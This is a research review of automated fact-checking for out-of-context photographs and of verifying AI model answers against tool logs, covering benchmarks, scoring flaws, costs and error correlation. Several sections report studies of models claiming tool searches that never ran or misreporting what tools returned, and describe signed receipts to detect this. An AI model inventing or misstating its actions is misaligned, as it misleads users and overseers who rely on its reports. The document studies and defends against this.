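Luo and colleagues expected their results to apply mainly to Western news in English. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) presents the first public test set for out-of-context images in Nepal. The set has 545 pictures, each with one true and one false caption, and most of the captions are in Nepali. Fact-checking organisations supplied 86% of the cases.

A detector that combined pictures and captions scored 94.6 out of 100 on a measure that is close to accuracy when half of the captions are false. But a model given only the captions scored 94.7. When Khatiwada replaced the test pictures with black rectangles or pictures from other cases, the combined detector changed at most one of its 228 verdicts.

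The main clue was punctuation. Among the true captions, 97.8% ended with a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, compared with 10.8% of the false ones. The true captions were also longer, averaging 108 characters compared with 72. A simple classifier that used only punctuation and script scored 92.5. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the two larger models, their scores fell to 73.9 with captions alone and 72.6 with pictures. The captions still contained some signal, but adding the pictures still didn't improve the scores.

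Khatiwada concludes that the scores measure how well a program can tell the two sets of captions apart, and recommends reporting, for every such test, the result for a program that sees only the captions. 5Pils-OOC could have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 wrote all its true captions using one formula and people wrote the false ones. COVE can't have learned that difference from 5Pils-OOC, since its training and worked examples came from NewsCLIPpings, but a detector trained on 5Pils-OOC could.

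M4FC covers ten languages, including Arabic, Tamil, Telugu and Turkish. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well across all ten as in English alone, while two of the three smaller open-weight models did much worse. Search results generally helped most where a model had trouble with the languages. Even so, no model scored above 80 out of 100 on a measure that combined performance on true and false claims. Surprisingly, the models did best in Telugu, which has relatively little text online. This part of the test included true claims written by GPT-4o, so differences in style may have helped there too.

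*MultiCaption* (2026) tests detectors on real claims in many languages. Each detector receives two claims about the same image and judges whether one of them presents it out of context. This is useful after a reverse image search, which often returns the same picture with conflicting captions, though finding a conflict doesn't show which caption is right. Most models improved substantially after training on the paper's data, especially data in several languages.

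## Automated systems that run the whole check

Each program described so far handles one part of a check. A full system receives a picture and its caption, identifies what information the check requires, searches for it, and returns a verdict with reasons. Cao and colleagues organised the main test of such systems, the AVerImaTeC competition of February 2026. Its 1,297 claims come from published fact-checks. Teams could use 793 for training and 152 for tuning, and the organisers kept the other 352 for the final test.

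One of the claims is that a picture shows Kamala Harris, the former US vice-president, with her parents. The picture dates from 2016, but Harris's mother died in 2009. A system needs both facts to disprove the caption. It may find the picture's date through a reverse image search, but it needs a text search to find out when her mother died.

### From the claim to the verdict

The third-placed system, built by Ullrich and Drchal, is the easiest to follow because it calls a large model only once. It starts with the words of the claim. The program has already cut the available web pages into passages of 2,048 characters and computed an embedding for each. It retrieves the 20 passages closest to the claim and keeps seven. To avoid filling those seven places with copies of one report, it scores each passage like this:

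- score = 0.8 × similarity to the claim − 0.2 × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

Suppose a passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim but 0.95 to one the program has already chosen. It scores 0.64 − 0.19 = 0.45. Another passage is slightly less similar to the claim, at 0.75, but has a similarity of only 0.30 to anything chosen so far. It scores 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54, so the program takes it first. This keeps out near-copies, although seven differently worded reports could still come from one source.

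The program then sends the picture to Google Lens and keeps up to nine readable pages that seem older than the claim. For the Harris claim, one of these pages might show the picture in 2016, and one of the seven passages might mention her mother's death.

GPT-5.1 receives all of this along with the picture, the claim, the claim's author, date and medium, and a few worked examples from the training claims. It writes up to ten questions and answers them from the sources or marks them as unanswerable. In this case, the questions could include when the picture was taken and when Harris's mother died. Each source has a number that shows whether it came from the text search or from a particular picture. The model has to cite a source number for each piece of evidence, so a reviewer can open the page behind each answer. In the same response, the model rates each of the four possible verdicts from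 1 to 5, picks the likeliest and explains the choice.

### More questions, more searches

*VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and Park, 2026) describes the winning system, which makes eight calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three, the model writes reports on the passages found by text search, the pages found by reverse image search, and how the texts and images fit together. In each of the next four, it adds five questions and answers. It can see the earlier ones, so after learning that the picture dates from 2016, it could ask whether both of Harris's parents were alive then. In the last call, it picks the ten most useful answers and gives a verdict.

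The reports seem to help a little. When Jung and colleagues left them out, the final score fell by 3.5 to 4.9 points out of 100 with each of three other models, though scores also varied by two or three points between runs. It is less clear whether asking questions in rounds helps because, as Cao and colleagues point out, no team compared it with asking everything at once.

*Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that took second place. It uses a single question and runs every search it has on every claim, because a system that chooses its own tools can choose the wrong ones. *REVEAL* (2026) describes a system that searches repeatedly for evidence against the claim. The idea is that a claim is often worded neutrally, while the pages that debunk it use quite different words, so a search for the claim's own words can miss them.

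*RW-Post* (2026) presents a later system that compares the picture with earlier copies found by image search to look for editing. It also compares the caption with the text of the pages in the search results to look for a false context. Another program looks for signs of AI generation. Keeping these findings separate could help avoid the chatbots' error of calling a real picture fake because its caption is wrong.

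These systems mostly follow a preset plan. The agent that Wang and colleagues built for their EviScene study instead chooses its next tool after each result. If a search suggests who is in a picture, for example, the agent can go back and read a sign in the background. The researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,872 investigations by a much larger model, and then on corrections to its own decisions. The trained model reached a correct verdict with sufficient grounds for 52.3% of the test images, up from 42.9% before training and slightly better than GPT-5.5 with the same tools. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the small model's advantage might not carry over to other pictures.

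### What counts as a correct answer

AVerImaTeC accepts only evidence that appeared before the claim did, and the organisers left fact-checking sites out of the material they supplied. A system is therefore in roughly the position of the first person to check the claim, but without some of the information that person could get. Fact-checkers used written evidence and reverse image searches for most claims. They also traced the source of the picture or video for 26.4% of the test claims and consulted people directly for 16.8%. What those people said would normally appear only in the finished fact-check, so a system has to reach the same verdict from other evidence.

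In another respect, the task is easier than real checking, because a system on the open web has no guarantee that its search results will include the decisive page. To spare the teams the cost of searching, Cao and colleagues supplied about 1,400 readable web pages per test claim from text searches and about 22 from reverse image search. They made sure the collection included the addresses of the pages that people had used to settle each claim, then added distractors by searching for similar claims with different names, dates or events. All the teams built on this collection.

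People also wrote a list of reference evidence for each claim, with about three items on average. A language model, Gemma 3, judges what share of these items a system has found. A verdict counts only if that share is at least 0.3:

- final score = claims with the right verdict and an evidence share of at least 0.3 ÷ all claims

A system needs to find one reference item if a claim has three, and two if it has four. This rule stops systems from earning credit for lucky guesses made without evidence, but a system can pass it with evidence that doesn't settle the claim. Suppose the reference evidence for the Harris claim is the picture's date and the year of her mother's death. A system that found only the date would have a share of 0.5 and could get full credit for answering "refuted", even though a picture from 2016 could show someone with their parents.

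### The winner got just over half right

The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.5455, which is 192 of the 352 claims. ADA-AGGR, the team behind *Take It All*, got 189, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. The organisers' simple baseline system got 40. The table leaves out one team, which scored 0.1591. Its last three columns show scores by claim type.

| Team | Main model | Final score | Supported (49 claims) | Refuted (275) | Not enough evidence (21) |
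|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5455 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.5369 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| AIC CTU (Ullrich and Drchal) | GPT-5.1 | 0.3466 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.2557 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.2358 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.1136 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The remaining seven claims had conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and only HUMANE got any of them right.

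REVEAL got none of the supported claims right, possibly because a system that searches so hard for evidence against a claim can easily miss evidence in its favour.

HUMANE gave the right verdict on none of the 21 claims that had too little evidence, while the baseline, which came last overall, got four right. The numbers are small, but the scoring also gives teams little reason to build systems that answer "not enough evidence". If a system has found less than 0.3 of the reference evidence, every verdict scores zero, so that answer scores no better than a guess. If it has found a little more, "refuted" is the verdict most likely to be right because most of the claims are false. A system built to win would therefore rarely abstain, though a newsroom would probably want it to do so quite often.

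The evidence rule made a large difference on the 152 claims for tuning. HUMANE's system gave the right verdict for 90.8% of them, but its score fell to 63.4% once the evidence also had to pass. ADA-AGGR's fell from 90.1% to 44.7%. Because 92.8% of these claims were false, a program that always answered "refuted" without looking at the images would have given more correct verdicts than either system.

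### Reasons to distrust the scores

False claims also make up 78% of the final test. Ullrich and Drchal warn that this makes the score a problematic guide to how a system would do in real use. Most ordinary captions or chatbot answers may well be true, in which case someone checking them would want to know how many true claims the system rejects. The published scores don't show this. HUMANE got credit for 65% of the supported claims, but the other 35% could include true claims that it called false, left undecided, or got right with too little evidence.

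A model may also have memorized the answer. Only 22 of the 352 test claims date from after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data end, so fact-checks of most of the others could have been in that data. HUMANE got 16 of the 22 newer claims right (0.7273), compared with 176 of the 330 older ones (0.5333). Cao and colleagues think the likely reason is that evidence on recent events is easier to find. HUMANE should have done worse on the newer claims if memorization were the main reason for its success, but 22 claims are far too few to rule out that memorization helped.

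The automatic judge of evidence is a more serious weakness. To test it, the organisers had members of the competing teams rate how fully the systems' evidence covered the reference evidence. They then measured the rank correlation between raters, where 1 means they put the material in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The correlation between two people was 0.50, which is only moderate. Between the judge, Gemma 3, and people it was 0.31, falling to 0.06 on evidence from the HUMANE system. HUMANE had submitted only text, which people often considered enough, but the judge was comparing it with reference evidence that sometimes included the picture from the claim.

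The form of the evidence can affect the score as well as its content. On the tuning claims, Ullrich and Drchal's system scored 0.31 when they submitted only its answers and 0.39 when they submitted each answer with its question and any matching picture. Human raters scored their evidence slightly above ADA-AGGR's, 3.84 to 3.5 out of 5, whereas the automatic judge had put ADA-AGGR well ahead. The raters checked only 25 claims per team, so this could be chance, and they agreed with the judge on which systems were best and worst. The scores are probably good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to measure exactly what share of claims a system can verify.

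### What one check costs

Ullrich and Drchal published what their system costs to run. For a claim with one picture, the bill looks like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5.1 | $0.013 on average |
| One Google Lens search | $0.003 |
| Scraping up to nine pages, at $0.006 each | up to about $0.05 |
| Total | $0.016 to about $0.07 |

Opening the pages can cost several times as much as the model that reads them. Ullrich and Drchal suggest using a free scraper instead of the paid service, which would lower the cost of a million checks from as much as $70,000 to about $16,000. The $70,000 figure counts only the nine pages that the system keeps. If a program scraped all 30 search results before removing the newer ones, scraping alone could cost $0.18 per picture.

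Neither total includes text searches of the web, because the organisers had already run them. The model's price is also low partly because Ullrich and Drchal used OpenAI's batch service, which is cheaper than getting immediate answers. The batch service would suit an overnight audit of the previous day's answers, but not a chatbot that must check a claim while a user waits.

The more accurate systems need more computing. HUMANE's system makes eight calls to a reasoning model for each claim, and Jung and colleagues list this computing demand among its limitations. ADA-AGGR's system took about six minutes per claim with Gemini 3 Pro. With a smaller open-weight model, Upravitelev and colleagues cut the time from 475 seconds to 76 by shrinking the pictures to an eighth of their size, and most of the scores hardly changed. Shrinking the pictures might be risky when a claim depends on a distant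 shop sign or a number plate.

### Knowing when the evidence is enough

Many programs abstain when they have low confidence in their verdict. But a program can be confident for a bad reason, such as finding ten pages that all repeat the same false post. *SAFE-MR*, the October study of rumour detection, proposes a system that separately estimates whether the claim is true and whether the evidence in hand is enough to decide.

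The study illustrates the difference with a real aerial picture of a flood and an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A news report about a flood in City A fits the caption, but nothing connects the report to this picture, so the system should abstain even though the caption is false. A record from Japan's mapping agency shows that the picture was taken over Mabi, Japan, in July 2018, which is enough to reject the caption.

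Supporting a caption takes more evidence than refuting it. If a caption gives a place and a year, a system would need to confirm both to support it, but a reliable record that contradicts either would refute it. Counting sources doesn't help with this, and SAFE-MR treats copies of one report as a single source.

The system gives a verdict only if it passes two tests:

- s ≥ 0.52, where s is the estimated probability that the evidence is enough
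- u ≤ 0.38, where u = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), and p is the estimated probability that the claim is false

The value of u runs from 0, when the system is certain either way, to 1, when it is split evenly. The system has to be about 93% sure of its verdict before it can answer. If p is 0.95, u is about 0.29 and the system can answer. If p is 0.90, u is about 0.47 and it abstains, however good the evidence seems.

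SAFE-MR learned to estimate s from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled and people then reviewed. A second person reviewed 600 of them and agreed with the first reviewer 82% of the time, so people also differ about how much evidence is enough. The training included altered evidence. Adding an irrelevant report should leave both outputs unchanged, but deleting the decisive page should lower s, because the system can no longer justify its verdict, even if the verdict is right.

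The main test used 600 posts, each with nine versions of the evidence. Some versions were complete, some had pages missing and some had misleading pages added. To keep the comparison fair, each method answered the same share of cases. At 80%, SAFE-MR was wrong in 8.5% of its answers, compared with 13.8% for a method that used only the confidence of the verdict. For 1,000 claims, that means 68 wrong answers instead of 110, with 200 claims left for people to check either way. At 60%, the error rates were 5.5% and 9.0%.

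These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. When SAFE-MR had to answer every case, its accuracy averaged about 78% across the nine versions, or about 219 errors per 1,000 cases. If only 68 of those errors were among the 800 cases it answered when allowed to decline, the other 151 were among the 200 it declined. It would then have been wrong on about 75% of the declined cases, while random guessing would be wrong on about half. Misleading evidence can make a system do worse than chance, but this effect is very large, and an independent replication would be useful.

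The case for training a system to recognise insufficient evidence is stronger. SAFE-MR identified 85.2% of the cases in which people had judged the evidence insufficient, compared with 68.6% for the same system without that part of the training.

### When someone has already checked the claim

AVerImaTeC withholds fact-checks from the systems it tests. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) provided them in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The study used only text, so the models didn't see the pictures or videos that some of the claims were about, such as a video said to show Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic".

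The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six grades, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they didn't have enough information. DeVerna and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives every grade equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. Without help, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions with built-in reasoning scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but the two Gemini models scored lower with search and hardly ever cited a page.

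In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles that a search program had picked as similar to the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average. GPT-4o scored highest at 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the matching summary was among the first three results for 96% of the claims. A model could often get the grade right by finding that summary and copying its verdict. The results show that looking up an existing fact-check works very well. To show that models can reason from good evidence, the researchers would have had to leave the verdicts out.

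Some of the gain from web search may have the same cause, since GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search much better.

For photographs, the equivalent would be a collection of pictures that people have already checked, which a program could search by fingerprint or embedding. It would work best when an old picture comes back with the same false caption. The recorded place and date could also help someone check a new caption, as COVE's context did in the test with students. The collection would have no information about a picture that first appeared this morning, and DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news.

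## Turning these practices into checks on AI model answers

A model's answer about a photograph usually contains several claims, and no single check can test them all. The design below splits the answer into claims, checks each one with a suitable method, and selects what to show the user. It works best if the company that runs the model also runs the checks, because outsiders usually can't see which tools a model used. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but no published study seems to have tested the whole design on answers about photographs.

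| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Software outside the model records every search and its results | Tested, mostly with other kinds of tools |
| 2. Split | A language model divides the answer into single claims | Tested |
| 3. Sort | A program labels each claim as visible, context, authenticity or the model's own action | Proposal |
| 4. Check | Each kind of claim goes to the tools that suit it | Tested mainly on visible claims |
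| 5. Record | The program saves the pages, matched images, dates and tool outputs | Newsroom practice, but a proposal for model answers |
| 6. Judge | The check returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided" | Tested, with moderate accuracy |
| 7. Act | The program passes, softens or withholds the claim, or refers it to a person | Proposal |

### Splitting the answer and choosing the checks

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early program that used tools to find errors in multimodal answers. It used an object detector to check whether things were in the picture, asked a multimodal model such as GPT-4V about colours and positions, and searched Google for facts. The same multimodal model then judged the results, so it could repeat its own mistake.

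*OmniHallu* (2026) describes a newer system that also covers video and audio. GPT-4.1 splits a description into single claims. For images, an object detector looks for the objects, and three multimodal models separately judge attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then weighs their votes and the reasons they give. This suits claims that anyone could check by looking at the picture, but the models can't establish from the picture alone when a photo of a flooded street was taken.

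Splitting a post into separate claims seems worthwhile. *SAFE-MR* divides each post into at most six claims and marks those that would change the post's meaning if they were false. Without this step, its score on a test with damaged evidence fell from 78.5 to 75.1 out of 100.

Choosing the right tool probably matters more. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) presents a system that learns which tools to call for each item. When its developers tried the candidate tools individually, a detector of AI-generated images scored 0.94, a program that checks consistency scored 0.44, and a fake news detector scored 0.35, so they dropped the last two. A fixed rule for each kind of claim would be less flexible than a learned choice, but a reviewer could easily see why a claim went to a particular tool.

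The last step depends on the verdict and on how much harm an error could do. A supported claim passes. If the evidence contradicts a claim, the program withholds it and returns the evidence to the model for a new answer, which goes through the same checks. An undecided claim can stay with softer wording if an error would do little harm, but if the claim is that a named person committed a crime, it should go to a human reviewer.

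A softened claim should specify what evidence is missing, as in "no dated copy found". Words such as "likely" are less informative, and CJR found that chatbots often used them even when they had correctly identified a photograph as real.

### One answer about a flood

Suppose someone uploads the Associated Press photograph of the Valencia floods that Grok placed in Venice, and a model answers that it shows people walking past piled-up cars in muddy water, in Venice, in November 2019. Suppose the model adds that the photograph is genuine and unedited, and that a reverse image search confirms the location.

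| Claim | Kind | What the check finds | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are walking past piled-up cars in muddy water | Visible | An object detector finds the people and cars, and a second model describes the water | Supported | Pass |
| The place is Venice | Context | AP's caption on the same picture names Valencia | Contradicted | Withhold |
| The date is November 2019 | Context | AP's caption gives 30 October 2024 | Contradicted | Withhold |
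| The photograph is genuine and unedited | Authenticity | AP published it, but the uploaded copy has no credentials | Undecided | Soften |
| The model ran a reverse image search | Model's own action | The log contains only text searches | Contradicted | Withhold |

AP's caption is good evidence because it comes from the agency whose photographer took the picture. Ten reposts naming Venice would not outweigh it. If the search had found no copy, the program would have needed to use weaker clues, such as the Spanish number plate. A person might also notice that the picture shows cars, while the historic centre of Venice has no car traffic.

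Checking the date takes more care than the table shows. A copy that first appeared online in October 2024 doesn't contradict a claim that the picture was taken in November 2019, because people often post old pictures. The date check here therefore depends on the caption. If the model had dated the picture to 2025, the copy alone would have been enough to reject the claim.

The program could settle part of the authenticity claim by comparing the upload with AP's version. If they match, the softened answer might read "AP published this photograph", which is more useful than "appears genuine" and which the reader can check.

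Whether the model really ran the search doesn't settle whether the photo shows Venice, so the program needs separate verdicts on the search and the location.

### Comparing the answer with the tool log

Copilot's invented report on the Myanmar photograph is an extreme case of a common problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gave 13 models calendar, weather, medical records and shopping tasks with simulated tools, and measured how often they reported results from tools that never ran. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open-weight model.

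The surrounding software caused much of this. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with another interface. Most of these models are now old, so the rates may be a poor guide to current chatbots. Simulating the tools probably mattered less. In a smaller trial, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

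Comparing an answer with the tool log should catch invented results without anyone looking at the image. Gurram's rule flagged an answer if it reported a result when no tool had returned anything. Another model agreed with 96.4% of the flags, but the rule missed about a third of the cases that model identified. Looking up a log entry is easier than recognising every sentence that implies a search, such as "this image has appeared in several newspapers".

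*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to make the log harder to fake. The software that runs a tool writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the query and the result, and facts such as the number of matches. It signs the receipt with a key that the model can't read. A search mentioned in an answer didn't happen if it has no receipt, and an answer that gives five matches is wrong if the receipt lists three.

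Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It caught fewer of the conclusions presented as direct findings (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%). Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error, which were equally common, average 87%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than those models make on their own.

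An outside auditor without access to the log can still use part of this method. When the software can't record an agent's tool calls, Basu's system opens each page the answer cites and checks that the page exists and supports the claim. For photographs, a program could also check that the page contains the picture.

A missing log entry doesn't always mean that the model invented a search. *Hearsay* (2026) compared the calls a model sent with the records coding agents saved. One agent's record lacked 37 of 412 calls. For 21 of these, the model had sent several calls at once, which the agent's software discards. A separate program should therefore log requests as the model sends them, including those the agent's software refuses.

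Even an accurate log can't show that the answer follows from what the tool returned. *ToolHACE* (2026), a test set for this problem, found that models often contradict a correct tool result, leave out important details or add unsupported claims, and that these errors are hard to detect. A log might show that a model found AP's Valencia caption and then answered "Venice". The program has to compare each claim with the content of the result.

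The model may also ignore what a tool returns. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that crop and enlarge parts of a picture before answering. They secretly replaced each crop with one from a random part of the same picture. DeepEyes, one of the six models, scored 83.3% on one test with the real crops and 83.8% with the random ones, so the content of the crops made almost no difference. The crops clearly mattered for other models. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, partly because it kept requesting new crops until it reached the limit. A log entry reading "zoomed in on the number plate" is therefore weak evidence that the plate influenced the answer. A company could run the same swap on a sample of answers to test whether its own model uses the crops.

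### Working out the place and date before reading the answer

A checker that first reads the AI model's answer, such as "Venice, November 2019", may look for signs of Venice. Giving the checker only the picture is safer. It works out a place and date, with reasons, and saves the result, which another program then compares with the model's answer.

Two experiments suggest why the order matters. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, such as the wrong colour for a cap in the picture. They tested ten open-weight models and counted only questions each model answered correctly without the sentence. On everyday scenes, the models recovered from the false sentence 49.8% of the time. A neutral sentence in the same position left accuracy at 94.3%, so inserting a sentence did little harm in itself.

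The models had access to the picture throughout. When the researchers replaced it with a written description containing the same fact, the models recovered in 86% of cases. High confidence beforehand hardly helped. On questions that a model normally answered with more than 99% confidence, it recovered only 47.5% of the time on average, with a range from 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84.0% for Gemma 4.

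Telling the models to check worked poorly because they then also "corrected" true statements. Training on examples of successful recovery worked better. These results don't transfer directly to a checker, which would read another model's claim in its prompt rather than in its own reasoning. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence to the prompt, some models became more likely to accept it and others became less likely to.

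In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested models in a role closer to a checker's. Each model saw a picture, a question and two answers, and chose the better answer. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human judges only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The models mostly favoured the answer with more detail. Depending on the model, accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when the more detailed answer was wrong than when it was right. Yet the same models often gave the right answer when asked the question directly.

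This is a serious weakness for checking photographs, because "Venice, November 2019" sounds more informative than "a flooded street, probably in southern Europe". Zou and colleagues raised the judges' accuracy by up to 9.8% by having them first correct both answers against the picture, then compare each original with the corrected version. The judge still reads the answers before it writes the correction, so a fully blind checker might do better. No published experiment seems to have compared the two methods for place and date.

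Blind checking also means hiding the user's caption and any place name in the question, since the models in GeoContext often repeated such hints. If the caption is written across the picture, the program should cover it but leave shop signs and number plates visible. The program will sometimes fail to tell the caption from this other text.

The blind result won't always settle the claim. If the checker returns "Valencia region" and the answer names a particular street there, the two are compatible but the street is still unconfirmed. The program then has to compare the picture with images of that street. It can save the blind result first, so that a reviewer can see whether the checker's result changed after it received the claim.

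Zhang and Wang used blind review when they selected photographs for GeoContext. A person and a model each reviewed 429 candidates without access to the other's decisions. They agreed on 80.0% of the pictures, mostly because the majority had no problems. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Nine pictures had GPS coordinates printed on them, which would have revealed the answer. The model flagged six of these, and the person excluded eight, one of them only because of the model's flag. If the person and the model had had each other's decisions from the start, they might have agreed more often but missed more problems.

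### Using evidence of a different kind

A second model is the easiest checker to add, but it may make the same mistake as the first. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test gave Pope Leo the name of an earlier pope, so a vote among them would have confirmed the error.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The share of false claims that both accept is:

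- false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a model and its checker each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Both would then accept 9.8% of false claims at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26, which is still about twice the independent rate. If the checker came from the same family but accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate checker helps more than one from a different family.

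Across 15 open-weight models, false agreement was similar whether or not the partner came from another family. Choosing a partner from another family lowered it from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Judging by the models' written outputs, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of all the claims tested were false because they came in opposite pairs, so the 37% figure would be lower for a set of mostly true answers.

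The opposite pairs also provide an easy way to spot some shared errors. A program can ask two models whether a photograph comes from Italy, and separately whether it comes from somewhere else. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, which the program can detect without knowing the true location. But two models that consistently answer "Italy" will pass even if the picture comes from Spain. The method therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors and can't show how many more there are.

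Adding more models doesn't help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a text task. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and the number of independent votes they were worth follows from a standard formula:

- effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, and that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors.

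Those results come mainly from text. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern with pictures. It measured how little a model's answer changes when part of an image is blurred, and found that models tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same pictures. The correlation averaged 0.51 between models in the same family and 0.37 between models from different families. Errors were most common on pictures where both models in a pair were insensitive.

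Checking an answer against an outside source usually helps more than getting another opinion. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges of written answers did much better when they could read the source document. The best judge without it had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, barely better than guessing, while the worst judge with it reached 0.775. SAFE-MR's results on images were similar. It was right for 84.6% of posts with complete evidence and 64.3% with no outside evidence.

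For the flood photograph, the outside source could be AP's copy, a street image of Valencia or a calculation of the sun's position. These sources can also fail, but their failures, such as a wrong camera clock or a missing street image, are unrelated to the model's tendency to read "Venice" into a shirt.

Web pages count as separate evidence only if they don't copy each other. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that merges near-identical reports by comparing short runs of words. It merged all copies with about 15% of the words changed, but only 40% of copies with about 30% changed, and none with about 45% changed. A false caption that people have reworded could therefore still look like several independent sources.

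### What each practice can prove

The verifiers' methods differ in what they can prove and in how much of the work a program can do.

| Practice | What it can prove | How far it automates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-log comparison | That a reported search did or didn't run | Almost fully, with access to the log | The log is incomplete, or the answer misreports the result |
| Reverse image search | That a picture existed by a certain date | Mostly | It finds no copy, can't open the page, or matches a similar picture |
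| Exif data | Little alone, but it can contradict a source's story | Fully, if the data exist | Most shared pictures have lost them, and anyone can change them |
| Content credentials | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Fully, if the file has them | Few files have them, and they don't cover the caption |
| AI watermark detection | That an AI tool made or edited part of the picture | Fully, where a detector exists | Some generators leave no mark, and a small edit can add one |
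| Geolocation | That a picture does or doesn't show a named place | Partly | Models confuse nearby places, and some areas have no street images |
| Shadow measurement | That a claimed time is impossible | Partly | There is no usable shadow, or the location is unknown |
| Comparing a caption with known facts | That the caption contradicts those facts | Mostly, once someone has found the facts | The facts are missing or wrong |
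| Measuring how well caption and picture match | Nothing alone, but it can show which pairs to check first | Fully | People choose pictures that suit their false captions |
| Questioning the source | Who took the picture and in what circumstances | Hardly at all | The source doesn't reply, or lies convincingly |

Most of these methods are better at contradicting a claim than at confirming it, so a program that combines them will often return "undecided" for true claims, especially about new pictures. It shouldn't treat those results as errors.

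### Checking 100,000 claims

Suppose a company checks 100,000 claims from its model's answers, 5% of which are false. The check catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any check:

- false claims flagged: 5,000 × 80% = 4,000
- true claims flagged: 95,000 × 10% = 9,500
- all flags: 4,000 + 9,500 = 13,500, of which 30% are right

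The check is right about most claims, yet seven in ten of its flags are false alarms, because there are 19 true claims for every false one. Small changes in the figures matter a great deal:

| False claims in the batch | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 13,500 | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 14,250 | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 5,900 | 68% |
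| 1% | 80% | 10% | 10,700 | 7% |

Catching more false claims hardly improves the quality of the flags. Making fewer false alarms does. Maxwell's program, which also compares agents' statements with signed records of their tool calls, shows how easily a test can hide this. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported statements and wrongly flagged 13 of 34 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its flags were right. At the same rates, the company's 100,000 claims would produce about 41,000 flags, only 12% of them right. (The program looks for claims that an agent changed something, such as a file, so it would also need adapting to catch an invented search.)

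People can't review that many flags carefully. At five minutes each, even the original 13,500 would take 1,125 hours, about 790 of them spent on true claims. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss flags without looking. A system like Ullrich and Drchal's would cost at most seven cents a claim to run, or $7,000 for the batch, but they say it should assist an informed user, not replace a fact-checker.

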